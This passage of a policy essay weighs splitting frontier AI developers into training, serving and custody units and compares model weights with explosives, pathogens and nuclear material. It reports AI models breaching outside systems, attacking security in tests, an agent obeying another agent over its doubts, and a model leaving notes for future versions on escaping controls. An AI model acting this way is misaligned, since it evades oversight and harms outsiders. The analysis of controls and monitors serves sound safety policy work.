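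The trainer needs the prompts that defeated its safeguards, but not necessarily the customer's name or unrelated conversations. The deployer could remove those before sharing flagged cases, and an independent auditor could check a sample of what it chose not to flag. The custodian should keep its own record of who used the keys. After an incident, the trainer, deployer and custodian should all have to preserve their logs and the exact version of the model involved, so that the company most at fault can't delete the evidence.

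A contract can also say which company reimburses the others, but a custodian with $1 billion can pay at most $1 billion. All three companies may prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and then none of them will enforce the clause requiring notice of incidents. A regulator could make the contract a condition of operating and give itself the right to enforce it. California already has a similar right because its attorney general signed the agreement that protects the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

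## What changes when the product itself is the hazard?

Ring-fencing protects a bank's deposits and payments by keeping riskier business in other companies. It works because taking deposits and making payments are fairly safe on their own. A frontier AI developer may have no comparably safe part. The weights that a custodian guards are the same ones that customers pay to use and that could do the harm, so a firm that receives a working copy also receives the danger.

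### Why there may be no safe core

The argument against copying the banks' solution has four steps:

1. Ring-fencing needs a line with the thing worth protecting on one side and the source of danger on the other.
2. In an AI developer, both are the same file. Customers may pay for a model's skill at finding flaws in software, for example, and that skill also makes the model worth stealing and dangerous if it misbehaves.
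3. A firm that cannot use the weights cannot train or serve the model, while a firm that can use them could do harm. If training and serving go to different firms, both firms are dangerous.
4. Limiting the model to approved users does not remove the danger, because approved use can also do harm.

Anthropic gave examples of the fourth step in a September 2026 report on misuse. According to the radio station WDBO, one request involved a grant proposal for research that would make chikungunya, a virus that causes severe pain and fever, more harmful. Anthropic said that such research could help with vaccines but also make the virus more dangerous. Better custody of the weights would not have prevented this request. Another example was a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's abilities and reproduce them in a different model. The people behind it did not need to steal the weights,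 because they could train their own model on its answers.

The argument is right that dividing the functions cannot remove the danger, but doing so can still reduce particular risks, such as theft. The argument also assumes that a developer has to divide by function. It could instead divide by model, keeping weaker models in an ordinary business and the most dangerous ones under much tighter rules. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's restricted clusters for its most sensitive models now cover inference as well as training, which is a step in this direction.

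Separating dangerous models from safer ones requires knowing how dangerous each one is. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that in February 2025, shortly before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. The company delayed the launch, tested the model for almost a week, and decided it was less capable than the team had feared. Anthropic wanted to sell the model and also decided which group it belonged in, so this kind of ring-fence needs an independent tester as much as the others do.

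### Danger before release

Makers of cars and toys test their products before selling them, because the main danger is to the people who use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach doesn't suit powerful AI. A safety test just before launch comes too late if someone has already stolen the model, an employee has misused it, or the model has acted against its developer's wishes during training.

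Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, looked more closely at internal deployment. They identified three ways in which it may differ from a public launch:

- The safeguards may be weaker. A developer has a commercial reason to protect customers from a faulty model, and less of one to apply the same protections to its own staff.
- Some employees have access that no customer gets, for example to versions that never refuse a request. Other AI systems inside the company may also be able to use the model.
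- The company uses the model for its most sensitive work, such as writing the code that trains the next model. Without firm limits, a model might be able to change its own weights or the systems that monitor it.

They acknowledged that much of this was speculative, because developers disclosed very little about internal use. One of their few examples was GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it. They also predicted that developers would keep some of their best models to themselves.

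Anthropic has since disclosed such a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's strongest product line at the time, and that Anthropic does not plan to release it. A committee that reviews only public releases would never consider Model 2, and a law barring trainers from serving the public would not affect it.

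The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the most that its models could do in a cyberattack. It had also left out other protections that its customers' versions had, and its monitors for dangerous reasoning did not cover these tests.

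OpenAI later tested what those protections would have done. It found that ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack the systems around it more than 100-fold. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI, which had improved the monitors using lessons from the incident, so they may overstate how well the protections would work against a new threat.

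These findings complicate the case for separating training from serving. The models escaped from OpenAI's research side, which was less well protected than its serving side. If a different company served the models, it would own many of the serving protections, and the trainer would have to build or license its own.

Separate custody would not have prevented the breach, because the models did the damage by acting over the internet. Custody became useful afterwards, when OpenAI shut the research model down, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. METR notes that a developer can end the risks of using a model if it stops running it, but that someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist. A custodian is well suited to guarding those weights when nobody needs to run the model.

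### Training also runs the model

Reinforcement learning alternates between running a model and changing it. After each round of scored attempts, the training software adjusts the weights, and the machines that run the model load the new version before the next round. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and change every ten minutes. If a separate company ran the model, the trainer would have to send it 144 versions a day, or 288 terabytes. Nobody could put each version through a full safety review before it ran. Sending new weights less often would reduce the traffic, but the model would then learn from attempts by an outdated version of itself. A workable rule must therefore let trainers run their own models, even though the July breach happened while a developer was running its own model.

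OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 affected training and inference. Right after the breach, it paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September after the model that got online during training reached another company's chatbot, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference together on 1 October, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. A separate company serving the public would have had no authority over the research machines, so it could not have ordered either pause.

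After July, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its training machines and the outside but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack these services, and in almost every one the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. An outside custodian needs similar connections to check who is asking for a key, send the key and collect logs. Each of these connections is also a possible way out for the model, so the custodian would have to test its own systems as thoroughly as the trainer's.

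Human feedback is another case where training looks like serving. Developers pay contractors to chat with a model and use the conversations to improve it. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran these chats without the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These chats were for training, but they carried the same risk as serving because people outside the company's staff could ask the model for dangerous help. If a law treated the chats as training, rules for companies that serve models would not cover them.

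A better rule might depend on what the model can reach and who can use it. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it began to require monitoring whenever its Astra model ran with tools, whether for training, testing or ordinary work. It estimated that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. That is a lot, but the rule covers training and serving alike.

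### When one AI model works in every unit

Separate units protect against a mistake or a bad order only if they don't all fail in the same way. AI now does much of the work that people in those units used to do. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the difference. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

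Suppose a trainer, a deployer and a custodian all use the same AI model to check requests to move the weights, and it misses one in ten improper requests. If all three checks miss the same requests, they are no better than one. Replacing one of the models with an unrelated model that is equally good would let through only one in 100 improper requests. The real benefit would be smaller, because models from different developers learn from similar data and their mistakes would overlap somewhat.

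A dishonest model would be a bigger problem than a careless one, because copies of it could cooperate. In the July incident described by OpenAI, an agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems but did so after another agent ordered it to. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model OpenAI used internally left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. If the developer and the custodian both used copies of the same model, a note like that could reach the custodian's copy, which would be responsible for refusing requests.

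However, copies of a model don't always behave alike. In July, some agents refused to join the attack, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Separate instructions and information can therefore give copies some independence. To preserve that independence, the developer and the custodian would have to prevent their AI systems from exchanging messages that people cannot read.

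Units can also fail together because they share equipment. During the incident, OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same intrusion reached both research and security monitoring, although they were different jobs.

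OpenAI has a good reason to use its strongest models for security, since a weaker one might miss an attack that a stronger one could carry out. A sensible compromise would be to use the strongest model to look for weaknesses and have a person or an unrelated model approve each transfer of the weights. Transfers are rare enough to allow a slower check, but a person may be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

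### Explosives, pathogens and nuclear material

Explosives, dangerous pathogens and nuclear material are also hazardous because of the same properties that make them useful. An explosive that couldn't shatter rock, for example, would be no use to a quarry. Yet controls on who holds these materials have lasted for decades, so a product's danger does not by itself make custody pointless.

Some of these controls involve separation. Many quarries hire a blasting company that keeps explosives at its own site, brings what it needs on the day and takes the rest away. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep live smallpox virus, and scientists need approval through the World Health Organization to study it there. Separation is weaker for nuclear fuel, which power companies usually hold themselves, though in most countries international inspectors check how much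 there is.

The rules in these industries also apply before a product is sold. Stix and colleagues reviewed several of the industries and focused on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered most like AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. They found recurring requirements to assess risks, limit who can use the product inside an organisation and share critical safety information. An AI developer could adopt all of these measures without splitting up.

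Weights differ from the three materials in ways that make custody harder:

| | Explosives | Dangerous pathogens | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theft leave anything missing? | Yes | Not always, because a tiny sample can grow | Yes | No |
| How much does it cost to make more? | A moderate amount | Little, for a skilled laboratory | A great deal | Almost nothing |
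| When is it in use? | Briefly, for each blast | During approved experiments | For years, inside a reactor | Constantly, if the model is on sale |
| What does the customer receive? | A blast at one site | Usually research findings | Electricity | Answers and actions |

The first two rows mean that a custodian of weights can't detect a theft by counting copies, because every authorised copy could still be in place after a thief had made another. Counting isn't perfect for physical materials either. In 2014, American officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storage room. But unlike a forgotten vial, a copied file may not stay in one place, because whoever has it can send it anywhere.

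Nuclear fuel is the best precedent for a product that earns money only in use. It can spend years in a guarded reactor because only the electricity has to leave. A developer that serves a model over the internet also keeps the dangerous object and sells what it produces. Unlike electricity, however, a model's answers can themselves be dangerous, because customers could use them to attack a hospital's computers or reproduce the model.

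A developer can't solve this by keeping the weights locked away most of the time, because its customers need the model running whenever they send a request. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from businesses that used its models in their own products. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches.

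Pathogens are the closest match because they can also multiply. Governments limit them to a few laboratories and vet the people who work there. Anthropic modelled its safety levels for AI on American biosafety standards. Restricting access in this way works for smallpox partly because nobody sells access to the live virus to millions of people. If only a small research team needed a model like Model 2, these restrictions would suit it much better than they would suit ChatGPT.

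A custodian also knows less about a model than about a chemical. Chemists understand what TNT does, and a second batch behaves like the first. OpenAI says AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of capability, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A custodian might therefore choose a model's level of security before anyone knows what the model can do.

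Unlike stolen explosives, which are ready to use, stolen frontier weights need powerful computers to run. This helps the custodian, because governments can control large computing clusters more easily than they can find a copied file. The protection weakens as chips improve and models need less computing power.

### Which designs reduce which risks

The table compares four designs with a company in which the same managers control everything. "Internal units" means separate training, serving, custody and assurance units under one chief executive. "Separate custodian" means an independent firm stores the weights and controls the keys, while the developer does the rest. "Separate server" means another firm serves the public from its own copy of the weights, while the trainer keeps its copies. A "full split" puts training, public serving and custody in three unrelated firms.

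A design graded "strong" blocks the main routes to harm, and one graded "partial" blocks some of them. "None" means the risk stays about the same, and "worse" means the design opens more routes than it closes. The grades are judgements based mostly on how each design works, because nobody has tried a separate custodian or a full split at a frontier developer.

| Risk | Internal units | Separate custodian | Separate server | Full split |
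|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | Partial | Partial | Worse | Partial |
| Misuse or tampering by insiders | Partial | Strong | None | Strong |
| Premature release | Partial | None | None | None |
| Misuse by customers | Partial | Partial | Worse | Worse |
| Harmful action by the model | Partial | Partial | None | Worse |

An internal custody unit makes theft harder by reducing the number of copies of the weights and of people who can reach them. An independent custodian can also refuse to release keys to badly protected machines. Both arrangements get only a partial grade because the training and serving machines still need working copies. Having a separate firm serve the model adds copies while the trainer keeps its own, which gives thieves more targets. In a full split, the custodian could impose the same security on the trainer and the serving firm. The full split's grade would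 fall to "worse" if many firms served the model.

Internal units make secret copying and tampering harder for insiders, but one chief executive can pressure all of them. An independent custodian gets a strong grade because a dishonest employee would need help from someone the developer can't dismiss, and the same is true of a full split. Neither design prevents an employee from misusing a model they are allowed to run, or a trainer from planting a fault in the training data. A separate server prevents the trainer's staff from quietly altering the version that customers use, but its own engineers may be able to reach the weights, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out.

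Whether a model comes out too early depends on who can refuse to release it. An internal assurance unit with that power helps, although the company's board can overrule it. A custodian that must supply the weights on request doesn't help, and neither does a serving company that wants to offer the newest model before its competitors. A full split combines these two firms with a trainer that still earns money from licences, so it doesn't help either. An independent body with a veto would improve every grade in this row, and a government could create that veto without splitting any company.

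When the hazard is misuse by customers, an internal assurance unit can set standards for filters without having to meet a sales target. A custodian can refuse to release the key unless the filters are running. If Anthropic's custodian had applied that rule to the contractors' chats, it could have noticed the missing filters long before eleven months had passed. But a custodian still couldn't tell whether a filter caught the right requests. Having a separate company serve the model makes misuse harder to control, because the trainer may not see the prompts that defeat its safeguards and each fix has to reach another company. A full split extends this problem to all public use of the model. Requiring the serving company to share flagged prompts with the trainer would remove much of this disadvantage.

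Internal units reduce the risk of harmful action by the model if someone outside the research team can stop an experiment. A custodian makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights to another computer but doesn't stop it from attacking that computer. A separate organization that serves the model has no control over what happens during training, so it barely changes this risk.

The full split gets its worst grade here because the trainer would lose direct access to the server's protections and would depend on more outside firms. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a configuration error, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Anthropic's models had also reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake. These cases show how an error at one company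 can release another company's model. Two cases don't prove that outside firms are more careless than a developer's own staff, and OpenAI's breach involved no outside firm.

Better training may reduce this last risk more than any of the four designs. After the breach, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems when they couldn't solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July breach, attempted an attack in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The test copied a known incident, so Astra might still misbehave in a situation nobody has thought to test.

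All the grades assume that each unit or firm uses different people, or unrelated AI models, to do its checking. If the developer and the custodian used the same model to approve transfers, both "strong" grades would drop to "partial", because a request that fooled the model when it checked for one would probably fool it when it checked for the other.
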